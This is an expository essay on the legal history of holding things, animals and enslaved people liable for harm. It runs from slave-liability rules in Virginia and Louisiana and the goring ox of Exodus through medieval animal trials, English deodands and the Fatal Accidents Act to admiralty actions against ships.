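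The historian Thomas Morris, whose survey Higginbotham and Kopytoff use, identified three models that judges could have applied to deliberate harm by slaves. They could have made owners pay regardless of fault, as they did for straying cattle. They could have treated a slave like a vicious domestic animal, so that the owner paid only if he had known of the danger. Instead, they compared slaves to free servants, although they refused slaves the wages and the freedom to leave that free servants had. This comparison made the owner liable for a slave's deliberate acts only if he had authorised them.

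A victim could get no compensation even after the wrongdoer was convicted. In 1731 a man named Barrett sued Gibson, who owned the storehouse where Barrett kept his tobacco. A Black woman, described in the case report as Gibson's, had deliberately burned down the storehouse and had been executed. Barrett lost because a master was not liable for a servant's wilful wrong. Higginbotham and Kopytoff think she was probably a slave. If so, Gibson could have sought public compensation for her execution.

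Virginia's legislators did make owners pay in some cases. An act of 1692 made an owner liable for any damage done by slaves who lived in quarters without a Christian overseer. This gave absentee owners a reason to supervise their slaves. Under an act of 1705, the owner of a slave who stole a hog owed the hog's owner 200 pounds of tobacco. Higginbotham and Kopytoff suggest that legislators imposed this payment because a stolen hog gave the slaves a substantial amount of meat.

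### Louisiana: pay, or give up the slave

Louisiana's lawmakers took more from Roman law. Under the Code Noir, a master who let other people's slaves gather on his property had to pay for any damage the gathering caused to neighbours. The civil code of 1825 made masters liable for all damage caused by their slaves' offences. A master could avoid paying by abandoning the slave to the victim within three days of the judgment, a form of noxal surrender. He lost this option if he had ordered the offence.

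The victim had to sell the slave at public auction and return any surplus to the owner, whereas in Rome he would have kept the slave. If a slave worth $1,000 burned down a barn worth $600, the owner lost $600, leaving aside costs, whether he paid the damages or abandoned the slave. As in Rome, the owner could not lose more than the slave's value. Even this limited liability would have been enough to compensate Parham, since almost any slave was worth more than fifty cents.

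Louisiana's rule covered carelessness as well as deliberate harm. In *Griffing v. Routh* (1856), slaves thrust a broadsword into a pile of fodder where they believed another slave was hiding, and killed him. The judges said it did not matter that the slaves had not meant to kill. Their owner had to pay for the dead man or give up the slaves responsible. When a hired slave did harm, Louisiana's judges looked first to the hirer, because the hirer was in control at the time.

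The owner was liable for damage but not for fines. In *Leigh v. Meurice*, a court had convicted an enslaved woman named Phoebe of hiding her own daughter, who was fifteen or sixteen and belonged to someone else. The law set a penalty of two dollars a day, payable to the girl's owner. The judges refused to make Phoebe's master pay it, but held him liable for any damage her offence had caused.

### Did the judges make efficient rules?

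In *The Bondsman Burden*, the economist Wahl (1993) studied cases about slaves killed or injured on railways, steamboats and other public transport. She found that judges compensated owners more readily than injured free people or their families, partly because a slave's life had a market price. By the 1860s, she argues, Southern law encouraged the people who could sue to take precautions when these cost less than the harm they prevented. *Laws of the deep South* (1999), a Times Higher Education review of her later book, *The Bondsman's Burden*, calls the wider argument "subtle and generally persuasive". The book also maintains that judges supported slavery without favouring every owner who sued.

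Lumpkin's decision on Ned fits Wahl's account well. Scudder's officers were in a better position to prevent the accident than Woodbridge, and making Scudder pay gave him a reason to hire careful officers. Ponton's defeat is also consistent with the account, since an owner who knew the risk could have charged for it. The refusals to compensate people like Parham and Barrett are harder to explain, because they removed much of the owner's financial reason to prevent deliberate harm.

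Finkelman, who first published his argument in 1987, explains the fellow-servant cases differently. He thinks most Southern judges rejected the rule because it would have cost slaveholders money and required slaves to criticise white colleagues. Without the rule, employers of hired slaves had to buy insurance, take extra precautions or pay for accidents, which put them at a disadvantage against Northern competitors. Wahl could answer that an efficient rule should produce such precautions. But efficiency in this sense included only the losses of people who could sue. Woodbridge received $500 for Ned, while Ned's own interest in staying alive was reflected only in his price. If a free white carpenter had died in Ned's place, his family would probably have received nothing from Scudder under Lumpkin's version of the rule.

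## Animals: from the goring ox to dangerous dogs

The rule for vicious animals, which Southern judges chose not to apply to slaves, is among the oldest in law. It appears in Exodus 21, in the case of an ox that gores someone to death.

### The goring ox

In the ESV Bible, the goring ox "shall be stoned, and its flesh shall not be eaten". The owner is liable only if the ox had gored before and he had been warned but failed to keep it in. In that case he must die too, or pay whatever ransom the community sets. TIPs' *Translation commentary on Exod 21:29* notes that the verse leaves open who had to give the warning, and that the Hebrew for failing to keep the ox in is literally "he did not watch it".

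The rules differ when the victim is a slave or another ox. *Exodus 21:28-36* includes the verses on oxen that kill each other.

| Victim | What happens to the ox | Owner who had no warning | Owner who knew and did not restrain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free man, woman or child | Death by stoning | Not liable | Death, or a ransom |
| Slave | Death by stoning | Thirty shekels to the slave's master | The same |
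| Another ox | Sale, with the price split between the two owners | Bears half the loss | Gives a live ox and keeps the dead one |

Suppose both oxen were worth 100 shekels alive and a carcass fetches 20. If the owner had no warning that his ox gored, he and his neighbour split the 120 shekels that the live ox and the carcass are worth, so each loses 40. If he knew, he gives his neighbour an ox worth 100 and keeps the carcass, so he loses 80 and his neighbour loses nothing. An ox that kills a person is always put to death and one that kills another ox never is, so the owner's knowledge affects his liability but not the ox's fate.

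People have disagreed about why the ox had to die. Evans (1906), in *The Criminal Prosecution and Capital Punishment of Animals*, connects the rule with God's covenant with Noah, which demanded a reckoning for human blood from every beast as well as every man. A church court in Berne explained it differently in 1666, after a prosecutor cited the ox to show that an insane man could hang for murder. The court answered that an ox has no law to break, so it cannot sin or be punished. The court said God had ordered the ox's death to make people abhor the deed, to stop the animal from hurting anyone else, and to punish its owner. But the last reason does not easily explain why an owner who had received no warning also lost his ox.

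### Rome: harm without a wrong

A Roman owner could be liable even if he had no warning that his animal was dangerous. Under the Twelve Tables, the owner of a four-footed animal that caused damage had to hand it over or pay for the harm, as he did for a slave's theft. Lawyers called such damage *pauperies*. A slave could commit a wrong, but Ulpian denied that an animal could, because it was, in Scott's translation, "deficient in reason". An owner could therefore be liable for a mule's kick even if nobody was at fault.

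Klausberger (2025), in *Actio de Pauperie*, explains this combination by the same shift from revenge to compensation that shaped the rule for slaves. A law attributed to Solon of Athens required the owner of a dog that bit someone to hand it over to the victim with a collar and a cord three cubits long. The victim received no money but could take revenge on the dog. The Twelve Tables added the option of paying instead. This history is plausible, although Klausberger concedes that there is no direct evidence that early Romans held animals themselves liable.

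Ulpian limited liability without fault to cases where the animal had acted with a wildness contrary to its nature, which Klausberger takes to mean a tame animal behaving savagely. The owner was liable if a horse kicked someone who was patting it, but if it kicked because somebody had hurt it, the victim had to sue that person instead. If mules threw their load because the driver had overloaded them, the driver was liable for his own carelessness. A free person who was injured could recover medical costs and lost earnings but nothing for disfigurement, because a free person's body could not be valued in money.

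The jurists still sometimes discussed animals as if they were parties to a quarrel. When two bulls fought and one died, Quintus Mucius asked which had started it. If the dead bull had, its owner had no claim. Yet when a groom led a horse past a mule, the horse sniffed at the mule and the mule broke the groom's leg, Alfenus allowed a claim against the mule's owner. Asking which bull started the fight let the jurists decide which owner should bear the loss when neither owner had done anything, without anyone having to believe that bulls could do wrong.

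As with slaves, the victim could claim against whoever bought the animal, and the claim could end if the animal died. This action did not cover wild animals. If a bear escaped and hurt someone, its former owner owed nothing under it, because he had stopped owning the bear when it got away. A person hurt by a dangerous wild animal could therefore have a weaker claim than one hurt by a domestic animal, unless he could prove that someone had been careless.

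### Pigs in court and weevils in church

No Roman jurist suggested prosecuting the mule, but from the thirteenth century courts in France and neighbouring countries tried and executed animals. Evans adopts a distinction between secular and church proceedings. Secular courts tried pigs, cows, horses and other domestic animals for killing people. Church courts proceeded against rats, locusts, weevils and other vermin that ate the crops, warning them to leave and cursing them if they stayed. The vermin had no owner who could lose them or answer for them, so only the secular trials involved animals that were both property and defendants.

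Pigs were the most common defendants. Gins (2023), in *Casting Justice Before Swine*, counts at least 52 legal actions against them between the thirteenth and nineteenth centuries, out of more than 200 known cases against animals. Most of the secular trials of the late Middle Ages concerned the death of a child. Pigs roamed the streets and could easily get into a house where a baby lay in its cradle.

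### The sow of Savigny

On the Tuesday before Christmas 1456, a sow killed Jehan Martin, a five-year-old boy, at Savigny in Burgundy. Her six piglets were with her, stained with blood. The officers of Katherine de Barnault, the lady of Savigny, locked up all seven pigs. On 10 January 1457 Nicolas Quarroillon, the local judge, heard the case in front of at least nine witnesses.

1. **The charge.** The lady's prosecutor accused the pigs of having "committed and perpetrated" murder and homicide. But he named their owner, Jehan Bailly, as the defendant, and said that the killing had happened through Bailly's fault.
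2. **The defence.** Quarroillon asked Bailly three times whether he wished to say anything against the execution of the sow. Bailly replied that he had nothing to say for the present. Nobody else spoke for her.
3. **The sentence.** After consulting lawyers and the custom of Burgundy, Quarroillon confiscated the sow and condemned her to hang by her hind feet from a tree. An executioner came from Chalon-sur-Saône, some sixty kilometres away, took her there on a cart and hanged her.
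4. **The piglets.** Quarroillon found no proof that they had eaten any of the boy. He offered to return them if Bailly paid for their keep and gave security to bring them back should such proof emerge. Bailly said that he did not acknowledge them and wanted nothing to do with them. In early February the judge awarded them to the lady as ownerless goods.

Bailly lost seven pigs but did not go to prison or pay a fine, although the prosecutor had blamed him for the death. Gins thinks he kept quiet to avoid punishment. He may also have decided that six unweaned piglets were not worth the cost of keeping them and the risk of a second hearing. Neither sentence gave the boy's family anything. Under Roman law, a father could at least have demanded the sow if the boy had survived with injuries.

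The sow was charged as a criminal, but the court handled her as Bailly's property. The judge invited Bailly to answer because he owned her, and the lady received the piglets because he gave them up, without any finding that they were guilty. Gins concludes that the court saw the pigs as livestock that had gone badly wrong, not as persons. The proceedings over the piglets support this, but the judge also asked which of them had eaten human flesh, and he would hardly have done so if he cared only about property.

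In 1499 a court near Chartres hanged a pig for killing a small girl and fined its owners, Jehan Delalande and his wife, eighteen francs. Evans explains that they were fined because the girl was in their care, not because they owned the pig. In 1567 a judge at Senlis had a sow hanged and threatened to fine or flog anyone who let such animals run loose.

An owner's influence could also save the animals. In 1379 three sows killed a swineherd's son at Saint-Marcel-lez-Jussey, where the local prior owned one of the herds and had the right to hold trials. His steward seized all the pigs present, including the prior's. The prior asked the Duke of Burgundy to spare most of them, and the duke agreed, provided that the three sows and one of the prior's pigs were killed.

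Valuable animals were sometimes spared too. Under a Burgundian custom, the local lord took an ox or horse that had killed someone and sold it for his own profit instead of having it executed. The same text ordered that "other beasts or Jews" who killed should hang by the hind feet, insultingly classing Jews with animals. Gins doubts that courts followed the exception for oxen and horses, since Dijon executed a horse in 1389.

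### Why try a pig?

Evans blamed the trials on "the common superstition of the age", in a passage quoted in *Medieval Animal Trials* (2013). He argued that people feared an unpunished killing would let demons take over the place. This may explain some cases, but nobody at Savigny mentioned demons. Prosecutions of animals of all kinds peaked between 1500 and 1700, so the trials were not a relic of an especially ignorant period.

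The historian Esther Cohen, in *Law, Folklore and Animal Lore* (1986), stresses that qualified magistrates passed these sentences in properly constituted courts. She places the trials between popular and learned legal culture. Her account fits the Savigny trial better, since the judge took advice and a counsellor of the duke presented the case. It is also consistent with the disapproval of some lawyers, such as Philippe de Beaumanoir, who wrote in 1283 that animals know neither good nor evil and so cannot answer for what they do. He suspected that lords held the trials for profit.

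The economist Peter Leeson offers a different financial explanation, this one for the church proceedings. He argues that the clergy encouraged belief in their power over vermin so that farmers would pay their tithes. Gins replies, citing Cohen, that the pressure for these proceedings came mainly from the public, while theologians and jurists often opposed them. Even if Leeson is right, his theory does not explain why a secular court would hang a sow.

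Beaumanoir's suspicion fits the custom of selling oxen and horses, but hanging a pig was expensive. In 1403 officials at Meulan spent about 69 sols on a sow that had killed a child, including 54 for an executioner from Paris. The lady of Savigny gained six piglets, but she also had to bring in an executioner. Her main gain was showing publicly that she could dispense justice.

Lords did fight over that power. In 1314 officers of the Count of Valois hanged a bull at Moisy for killing a man. Evans reports that judges later ruled that the bull had deserved to die, but that the count had no jurisdiction there. This explanation works best where lordship was contested, and Gins is probably right that no single motive explains every trial.

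Some supposed animal trials may never have taken place. Many writers begin the history with a pig that the monks of Sainte-Geneviève burned at Fontenay, near Paris, in 1266. Evans calls the pig "convicted". In *The Pig That Was Not Convicted of Homicide*, Frank checked the two surviving versions of the source and found only that the abbey's steward burned a pig that had eaten a child, with no mention of a charge, a judge or a sentence. Frank thinks the villagers probably burned the carcass because they considered it impure.

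Evans is also careless with details. He writes that the sow hanged at Falaise in 1386 was dressed in a man's clothes, but Gins notes that the executioner's receipt mentions no clothes. He gives the age of the girl near Chartres as five and a half, but the sentence he prints gives it as one and a half. His copy of the Savigny judgment omits a line, so the sow appears to belong to Jehan Martin, the victim. That judgment is known only from a nineteenth-century transcript, because nobody has yet relocated the original. Savigny is still among the best-documented trials. Any count of the trials could be too low as well as too high, because courts lost many of their records.

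### Keepers and dangerous dogs today

Modern courts no longer charge the animal and instead hold the people in charge of it responsible. In England, the Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper liable, meaning anyone who owns or possesses the animal. If a child under sixteen owns it, the head of the household is also a keeper.

The Act divides animals by species. A species is dangerous if people in the British Islands do not commonly domesticate it and its adults are likely to do severe harm unless restrained. The keeper of a tiger must pay for any damage it does, even if the cage was sound and the tiger had always been gentle. For dogs, horses, cattle and other ordinary animals, a victim who relies on this part of the Act must prove three things:

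1. The animal was likely to cause that kind of damage unless restrained, or any such damage was likely to be severe.
2. The likelihood came from a characteristic that is unusual in the species, or that is usual only at particular times or in particular circumstances, such as the aggression of a bitch with pups.
3. The keeper knew of that characteristic.

The third condition resembles the warning in Exodus, but it can be much easier to meet. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened a group of horses out of their field at night, and one collided with a car on a Devon road and injured the driver. Although the keepers had not been careless, the House of Lords held them liable by three votes to two. Horses normally bolt only when terrified, and the keepers knew that horses do this. On this reading, a keeper can be liable for a first accident with an ordinary horse, because knowing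 how the species behaves is enough. The dissenting judges thought this took strict liability too far.

English law also closes some of the gaps that Roman law left. A keeper cannot hand over the animal instead of paying, so liability is not capped at the animal's value. Selling the animal after an accident does not pass the claim to the buyer. Someone whose bear escapes remains its keeper until another person becomes its keeper. A keeper is not liable if, for example, the damage was wholly the victim's own fault or the victim had voluntarily accepted the risk.

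English magistrates can still order the destruction of a dangerous dog that its owner does not keep under proper control, a power they have had since 1871 and can use without convicting anyone of a crime. Under the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, the owner commits an offence if the dog is dangerously out of control, and so does anyone else in charge of it at the time. If the dog has injured someone, the court must order its destruction unless satisfied that it is no danger to public safety. In deciding this, the court considers the dog's temperament and past behaviour, and whether the person who would look after it is fit to do so.

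This test keeps only one of the Berne court's three reasons for killing the ox, the prevention of further harm. A court can therefore spare a dog that has bitten someone, whereas Exodus required the death of any ox that had killed a person. The court may let the dog live on condition that its owner keeps it muzzled or on a lead, much as Quarroillon offered to release the piglets in return for security. If the court orders the dog destroyed, the convicted person may also have to pay the cost. The dog has no right to appeal, but an owner who was not the offender does.

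## Deodands: forfeiting the object that killed

When a pig killed a child in England, a coroner's jury could declare the pig a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God", and the Crown took the pig or its value. Juries also declared horses, carts, ladders, boats and eventually railway engines deodands, until Parliament abolished the practice in 1846. The procedure was simpler than a trial, and nobody charged the animal or object with a crime. Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry*, a history of how the practice ended, explains that jurors named the animal or object as part of their account of the death.

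### The inquest

The coroner was a county officer who looked after the Crown's interests. After a sudden or violent death, he held an inquest at the scene, in sight of the body, with jurors from the neighbouring towns. They decided how the person had died and whether an animal or object had caused the death. If one had, they named it and valued it. In medieval London, William Bonefaunt was drunk and relieving himself at the top of a stair when he fell head first and died. The jurors valued the stair at sixpence, and a sheriff had to account for the money.

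The Crown could take the object even if its owner was innocent. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, in *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, gives the example of a man who kills someone with another man's sword. The Crown could take the sword, so every indictment for homicide had to state the weapon and its value, such as a penknife worth sixpence.

In principle the king's almoner spent the proceeds on charity, or in Catholic times on masses for the dead person's soul. But in many places kings had granted the right to deodands to lords of manors and other local powers, a practice Blackstone called a "perversion of their original design". The victim's family had no right to any of the money.

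### Moving and still things

How much was forfeited depended mainly on what had been moving. If a man fell while climbing the wheel of a standing cart, the Crown could take only the wheel. If the cart ran over him, it could take the cart and its load, because their weight had made the injury worse. Lord Campbell, a leading lawyer in the House of Lords, went through these rules in February 1845 when he proposed to abolish deodands. His speech is in Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament.

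| How the person died | What the Crown could take |
|---|---|
| An adult fell from the wheel of a standing cart | The wheel |
| A child fell from a standing cart | Nothing |
| A moving cart ran over an adult or a child | The cart, its load and its horses |
| Someone fell from a ship in fresh water and drowned | The ship and its cargo |
| Someone fell from a ship at sea and drowned | Nothing |
| The door of a house fell on someone | Nothing, because the door was part of the land |

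The exemption at sea existed because the coroner had no authority there and admiralty courts had their own way of proceeding against ships. The exemption for things fixed to land was less consistent. Campbell told the Lords that if a man fell from his horse into a mill-race and the mill wheel killed him, both the horse and the wheel were forfeit, although a mill wheel seems as much a part of the land as a door.

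Lawyers also struggled to explain why the owner forfeited nothing when a child had a fatal fall from a standing cart. The seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale said that a child cannot take care of itself. Blackstone replied that this should have made the owner more careful, and suggested instead that a young child had no sins and so needed no masses. Kirton-Darling reports a more convincing explanation from the historian Anna Pervukhin, which is that most children died at home and jurors did not want to punish grieving parents. Later writers turned this practice into a rule of law.

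### How juries moved the blame

Jurors chose both the object to forfeit and its price, which gave them a good deal of freedom. In August 1386 a ten-year-old German boy, Maynard Fanyeheline, was standing on a ship in the port of Boston, Lincolnshire, when he had an epileptic seizure. He fell, hit his head on some rocks and died two days later. The jurors could have declared the ship a deodand. Instead they blamed the rocks, which they valued at fourpence, too little to hurt anyone. Butler (2020), in *Carts, Ships, and Trains*, sees this as compassion for the ship's owner. Later rules would probably have exempted the ship, since a child had fallen from something at rest, and perhaps the rocks too, as part of the land, but the jurors of 1386 had no such rules.

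Other juries also found ways to reduce the forfeit. When a fulling mill in Buckinghamshire killed a man in 1377, the jurors declared only the moving part forfeit and valued it at three shillings, so the miller kept his mill. The next year, a boatman standing on a manure heap at Billingsgate wharf drowned when it collapsed. The jurors blamed the bottom of the heap and valued it at nothing. Juries could also undervalue an object, since officials found it easier to collect its appraised value than to seize it.

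Juries could be harsh as well. In 1336 a drunken sailor slipped while climbing down a rope from a ship's mast, and the jurors valued the rope at ten shillings, more than the price of a decent cow. Butler wonders whether they wanted to punish the shipmaster for failing to control his crew. In Bedford in 1272 a man went up into a church belfry to look for pigeons and fell through an opening. The jurors charged sixpence for the ladder he had climbed to get in, although he had not fallen from it. A local prior had taken the ladder without permission, and Kirton-Darling thinks the jurors may have been punishing the prior.

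People who profited from deodands had reason to stretch the rules. In 1313 a merchant's servant drowned near Littleport with £50 of his master's money sewn into his shirt. The Bishop of Ely held the right to deodands there, and his officials declared the money the cause of death. The king asked for its return but promised the bishop compensation. Butler thinks the bishop's claim made a mockery of the practice, and doubts that the coins drowned the servant. One of her readers objected that £50 in silver would have weighed about fifty pounds, which makes the officials' finding less absurd.

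Owners tried to avoid forfeiture. The Earl of Lincoln fled with a horse worth 40 marks in 1285, and had to pay its value and a fine. In a story collected to prove a bishop's sainthood, parents whose oxcart had crushed their son hid his body in bed because they feared losing the cart and oxen. The saint revived the boy, so they kept both the cart and the animals. Members of the House of Commons complained in 1377 that forfeitures were ruining shipowners, and in 1381 that men were reluctant to build new ships. The king offered to consider individual pleas but kept his right to forfeitures.

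### Railways and the Sonning accident

Historians have usually described deodands as fading after the Middle Ages and reviving with the railways. The decline may have been smaller than it appears in the records, since Kirton-Darling cites valuable deodands in eighteenth-century Yorkshire. But the sums did rise sharply with the railways. The first known railway deodand, in 1833, was £2 on a wagon of sand that had contributed to a girl's death. In 1841 a legal magazine reported that deodands had risen during the previous year to £500, then £800, then £2,000.

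Jurors sometimes said openly that they were using a deodand to express disapproval. In November 1840 The Spectator reported an inquest on Thomas Wadeson, who was steering a steam carriage through London when it ran out of control into a silversmith's shop. The jurors returned a verdict of accidental death and set a deodand of £10 to show that they thought such machines too dangerous for common roads.

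On Christmas Eve 1841 a Great Western Railway train ran into earth that had slipped onto the line in Sonning Cutting, near Reading. The third-class coaches were between the engine and the heavy goods wagons, which crushed them. Eight passengers died there and a ninth in hospital. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the company's engineer, told the inquest that the coaches were in the safest place, because at the back of the train they could have been hit by another train. But the jurors blamed the company for putting passengers so near the engine and for not keeping a proper watch on the cutting, and set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine, tender and carriages. A second jury added £100 for the man who died in hospital.

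The *Times* reported that the friends of the dead would receive £100 each. They wrote to Robert Palmer, the lord of the manor, who replied that the money might not even belong to him and that it was too early to say how it would be distributed. Judges later overturned both deodands. Kirton-Darling notes that the company's accounts show no payment to Palmer, though the company did pay hospital bills for the injured.

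The Court of Queen's Bench, which reviewed inquests, struck down many of the large railway deodands, often on technical grounds. Campbell raised a more basic objection. If the company had been grossly negligent, he said, the jurors should have found somebody guilty of manslaughter, and a deodand was the wrong remedy. If nobody had been negligent, the law called for a deodand, but jurors then rarely wanted to impose one. So the finding of negligence that led jurors to set a large sum also gave the company a reason to challenge it. Campbell's account of the law is open to doubt, because he also accepted that a murderer's borrowed sword was forfeit, even though the killing was a crime.

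Courts could reject even carefully drafted findings. In a July 1846 debate recorded in Hansard, Thomas Wakley, a doctor, MP and coroner for Middlesex, described a £2,000 deodand on the London and Birmingham Railway. The company had kept on a man who had already committed serious offences, and his carelessness had contributed to a fatal accident. Wakley expected the judges to be hostile to a medical coroner, so he had solicitors draft the inquest's findings, then asked the Attorney General and another leading barrister to check them. Both thought the findings sound, but the Queen's Bench threw them out. Wakley said the judges had treated them as "almost worse than waste paper".

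### Why Parliament abolished deodands

Two months after the Sonning accident, an MP named Ewart asked why people injured on railways could claim compensation when the families of those killed could not. According to Hansard, the Attorney General replied that he knew of no plan to change the law.

The difference went back to a rule, confirmed by a court in 1808, that nobody could sue over a person's death. A father could sue a coach owner whose carelessness had broken his son's leg, but not if the boy had died. Lawyers defended the rule by saying that no sum could compensate for a life. Hansard records that Lord Brougham ridiculed this argument in April 1846. He said that because judges could not give an infinite sum for a life, they gave nothing. A careless railway company was therefore better off if its victim died, unless the jurors set a deodand that the courts did not overturn.

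In 1845 Campbell complained that deodands came from a belief in masses for the dead, which he thought had no place in a Protestant country. He found the distinctions between fresh and salt water, or between a wheel and a whole wagon, absurd. He also objected that coroners' jurors, angry after a violent death, used deodands to punish companies that were not on trial before them. But he admitted that the threat might make coach owners and railway directors more careful, and said he would not abolish deodands unless victims' families gained a right to sue.

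His bill failed that year, and he tried again in 1846. In May Lord Denman, the Lord Chief Justice, called deodands a remnant of "a barbarous and absurd law" but also, according to Hansard, "the only security now against death being caused by reckless conduct". He therefore saw their abolition as a strong argument for the compensation bill. Denman's own court had done much to weaken that security, and he had himself struck down a deodand of £800 in 1842.

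James Stuart Wortley, the main opponent in the Commons, accepted that the law was absurd but argued in August that deodands were a cheap and quick way for the poor to get compensation. Some earlier cases supported him. In 1825 the Crown granted two London widows money from the property involved in their husbands' deaths: £50 from a coach and horses, and £10 from a cask of ginger. In 1833 jurors threatened a shipowner with a deodand and apparently got him to support a widow instead. But these families depended on the goodwill of the Crown or the skill of the jurors, and the friends of the Sonning victims seem to have received nothing.

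The Attorney General, John Jervis, replied to Wortley that the payment had a basic flaw because it depended, in Hansard's words, on "the value of the instrument of injury" and not on the extent of the injury. Redirecting the money to families would also have led lords of manors to demand compensation for their lost income. MPs rejected Wortley's call for a committee of inquiry by 51 votes to 6.

Butler says that railway interests largely pushed through the abolition of deodands, but the debates complicate this account. Campbell paired abolition with a compensation bill, and he feared that railway shareholders in the Commons would help to defeat the measure. He had heard that one company alone could muster eighty votes. Railways had good reason to want abolition without the compensation bill, but abolition was worth less to them than it seemed, because the Queen's Bench was quashing almost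 every deodand that companies challenged.

### Paying the family instead

Parliament called the old law "unreasonable and inconvenient" in *Deodands abolition (1846) (Imp)* and ended it from 1 September 1846. The *Fatal Accidents Act 1846* received royal assent eight days after the abolition act. It let families sue anyone who would have owed the victim damages if he had lived. The claim was for the benefit of the victim's wife, husband, parents and children. Campbell predicted in Hansard that juries' awards would teach careless railway companies "a proper lesson".

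Suppose a carter carelessly runs over a man whose family loses £300 in support. The cart, horse and load are worth £20. Now suppose a train worth £2,000 kills a man with no close family, although the railway took every reasonable precaution.

| | Deodand, at full value | Fatal Accidents Act |
|---|---|---|
| Careless carter | £20 to the Crown or a local lord | £300 to the family, if he can pay |
| Careful railway | £2,000 to the Crown or a local lord | Nothing |

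A deodand gave the carter little reason to drive carefully and could punish the railway for an accident it could not have prevented. Jurors had often reduced the amount by choosing a cheaper object or a lower value, but they could not properly charge the carter more than his cart, horse and load were worth. The Act removed that limit. The Attorney General pointed out in the July debate that it would also create a new inequality, because if one accident killed a labourer and a man with an income of £10,000 a year, their families would recover very different amounts.

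The right to sue was also less useful than it looked. Kirton-Darling explains that families had to prove negligence and financial loss in a formal court, and many could not afford to try. Workers' families did especially badly because the fellow-servant rule still applied, so a widow could not recover damages from her husband's employer if a co-worker's carelessness had killed him. A mines inspector wrote in 1853 that "all interests are arrayed against the survivors", however gross the neglect that had killed a husband.

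## Ships and seized goods as defendants

Parliament abolished deodands, but admiralty courts, which hear maritime cases, still let a claimant sue a ship itself instead of its owner. In this procedure, called an action in rem, the court papers name the ship as the defendant. A claimant who wins is paid out of the value of the ship, whereas the Crown or a local lord kept the value of a deodand.

### How to sue a ship

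Suppose a cargo ship called the *Heron* is leaving Baltimore when its crew carelessly hit a fishing boat and cause $500,000 in damage. The ship sails on. It belongs to a foreign company with no office or money in the United States. A year later the *Heron* returns to Baltimore, and the fisherman sues.

1. **Arrest.** The fisherman files a claim against the *Heron*. If it looks sound, the court issues a warrant, and a federal marshal takes custody of the ship.
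2. **Notice.** The marshal leaves the papers with whoever is in charge on board. If the ship stays under arrest, the fisherman must also publish a notice, so that the owner, lenders and other creditors can come forward.
3. **Release on security.** An idle ship loses money every day, so its owner usually offers a bond or an insurer's written promise to pay, and the ship leaves. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Palmyra* (1827), Justice Joseph Story called such security "a mere substitute for the thing itself".
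4. **Judgment.** The judge decides whether the people navigating the *Heron* were at fault. An owner who stays away can lose the ship, but the judgment does not reach the owner's other property.
5. **Sale.** If nobody has given security, the marshal auctions the ship. The court pays the creditors in a set order of priority, and the buyer takes the ship free of all earlier claims. If the *Heron* fetches only $300,000, the fisherman is at least $200,000 short.

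The fisherman acquired a maritime lien, a claim attached to the ship, at the moment of the collision. If the owner sells the *Heron* privately before the arrest, the lien stays on the ship, even if the buyer didn't know about the collision. Similarly, when a Roman slave stole something and was then sold, the victim could bring the claim against the new owner. The fisherman can lose the lien by waiting too long to enforce it, and a court sale of the ship ends it.

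### The ship as the offender

American judges explained this procedure by treating the ship as the wrongdoer. In August 1822 a United States warship captured the *Palmyra*, an armed brig with a Spanish commission to attack enemy shipping. The commission described a 93-ton schooner under a different captain, and the brig's crew had plundered two other vessels. Under an 1819 act, a court could condemn, or declare forfeit, any ship from which someone had committed a "piratical aggression". The owners objected that no court had convicted anyone of piracy.

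Story replied that a conviction was unnecessary. At common law the Crown could take a felon's goods only after convicting him, because the loss was part of his punishment. But in customs and admiralty cases the offence belonged to the ship or goods: "The thing is here primarily considered as the offender". Story added that Congress had set no personal punishment for some of the acts the statute covered, so requiring a conviction would have made the statute useless. The *Palmyra*'s owners still got their brig back, because the justices disagreed about the facts and left the lower court's acquittal in place, but the owners lost the $10,288.58 that the lower court had awarded them for the capture.

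The owners in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844) were less fortunate. Their brig left New York in June 1840 for a trading voyage to the Pacific coast. The captain, Joseph Nunez, forgot to wind the chronometer he needed for navigation, so he fired a blank to stop another ship and borrow one. He then fired live shot at several more ships. His men boarded one of them, a Portuguese vessel, at night. They charged its captain twenty dollars for the shot Nunez had fired at him and took a jar of sweetmeats and a dog. In Brazil the crew reported Nunez to the American consul, and a warship seized the brig.

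The government admitted that the owners, a New York firm, had neither planned nor authorised any of this, but the justices still condemned the brig. Story quoted an earlier opinion by Chief Justice John Marshall, who conceded that "inanimate matter can commit no offence" but reasoned that a ship is set in motion by its crew, whom the master directs. Story added that proceeding against the ship was often "the only adequate means of suppressing the offence or wrong", or of compensating the victim.

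The justices returned the cargo, which belonged to the same firm. Story reasoned that the statute did not mention cargo and that the owners were innocent. He had just held that their innocence could not save the ship, and he did not fully explain why it should help save the cargo. The idea of a guilty ship does give a reason to treat the two differently, since the cargo had attacked nobody. However, an English coroner's jury could forfeit a moving cart's load along with the cart.

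### A pilot the owner had not chosen

In both cases the owners had at least put the captain in charge. In July 1863 the British steamship *China* was leaving New York under a local pilot when it ran into the brig *Kentucky* and sank it. New York law required foreign ships to take a licensed pilot, and the first one to offer his services was entitled to the job. The pilot alone was to blame for the collision, and the *China*'s owners argued that they should not have to pay for the mistakes of a man the state had forced on them.

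English judges would have agreed with them, but in *The China* (1868) the U.S. Supreme Court held the ship liable. Justice Noah Swayne explained that its liability came from maritime law, not from the rules about employers and employees. If the *Kentucky*'s owners could sue only the pilot, he wrote, their remedy would often be "a mere delusion", because the worse the accident, the less likely the pilot was to be able to pay for it.

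Swayne also gave reasons that would apply to an ordinary employer. The owner paid the pilot and benefited from his work, and the master could take over from him in an emergency. Two other justices agreed with the result but denied that New York had really compelled anyone. They thought an owner who sends a ship to a port accepts its rules.

A later accident under the same pilotage rules shows why it mattered whether a victim could sue the ship itself. The French steamship *La Bretagne* damaged a pier in New York harbour while a compulsory pilot was in command. Admiralty courts did not then hear claims for damage on land, so the pier's operator had to sue the ship's owner in an ordinary action, and lost. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Homer Ramsdell Transportation Company v. La Compagnie Generale Transatlantique* (1901) that at common law an owner is not liable for damage caused by a compulsory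 pilot. If *La Bretagne* had hit another ship instead of a pier, the other ship's owner could have had *La Bretagne* arrested and sold.

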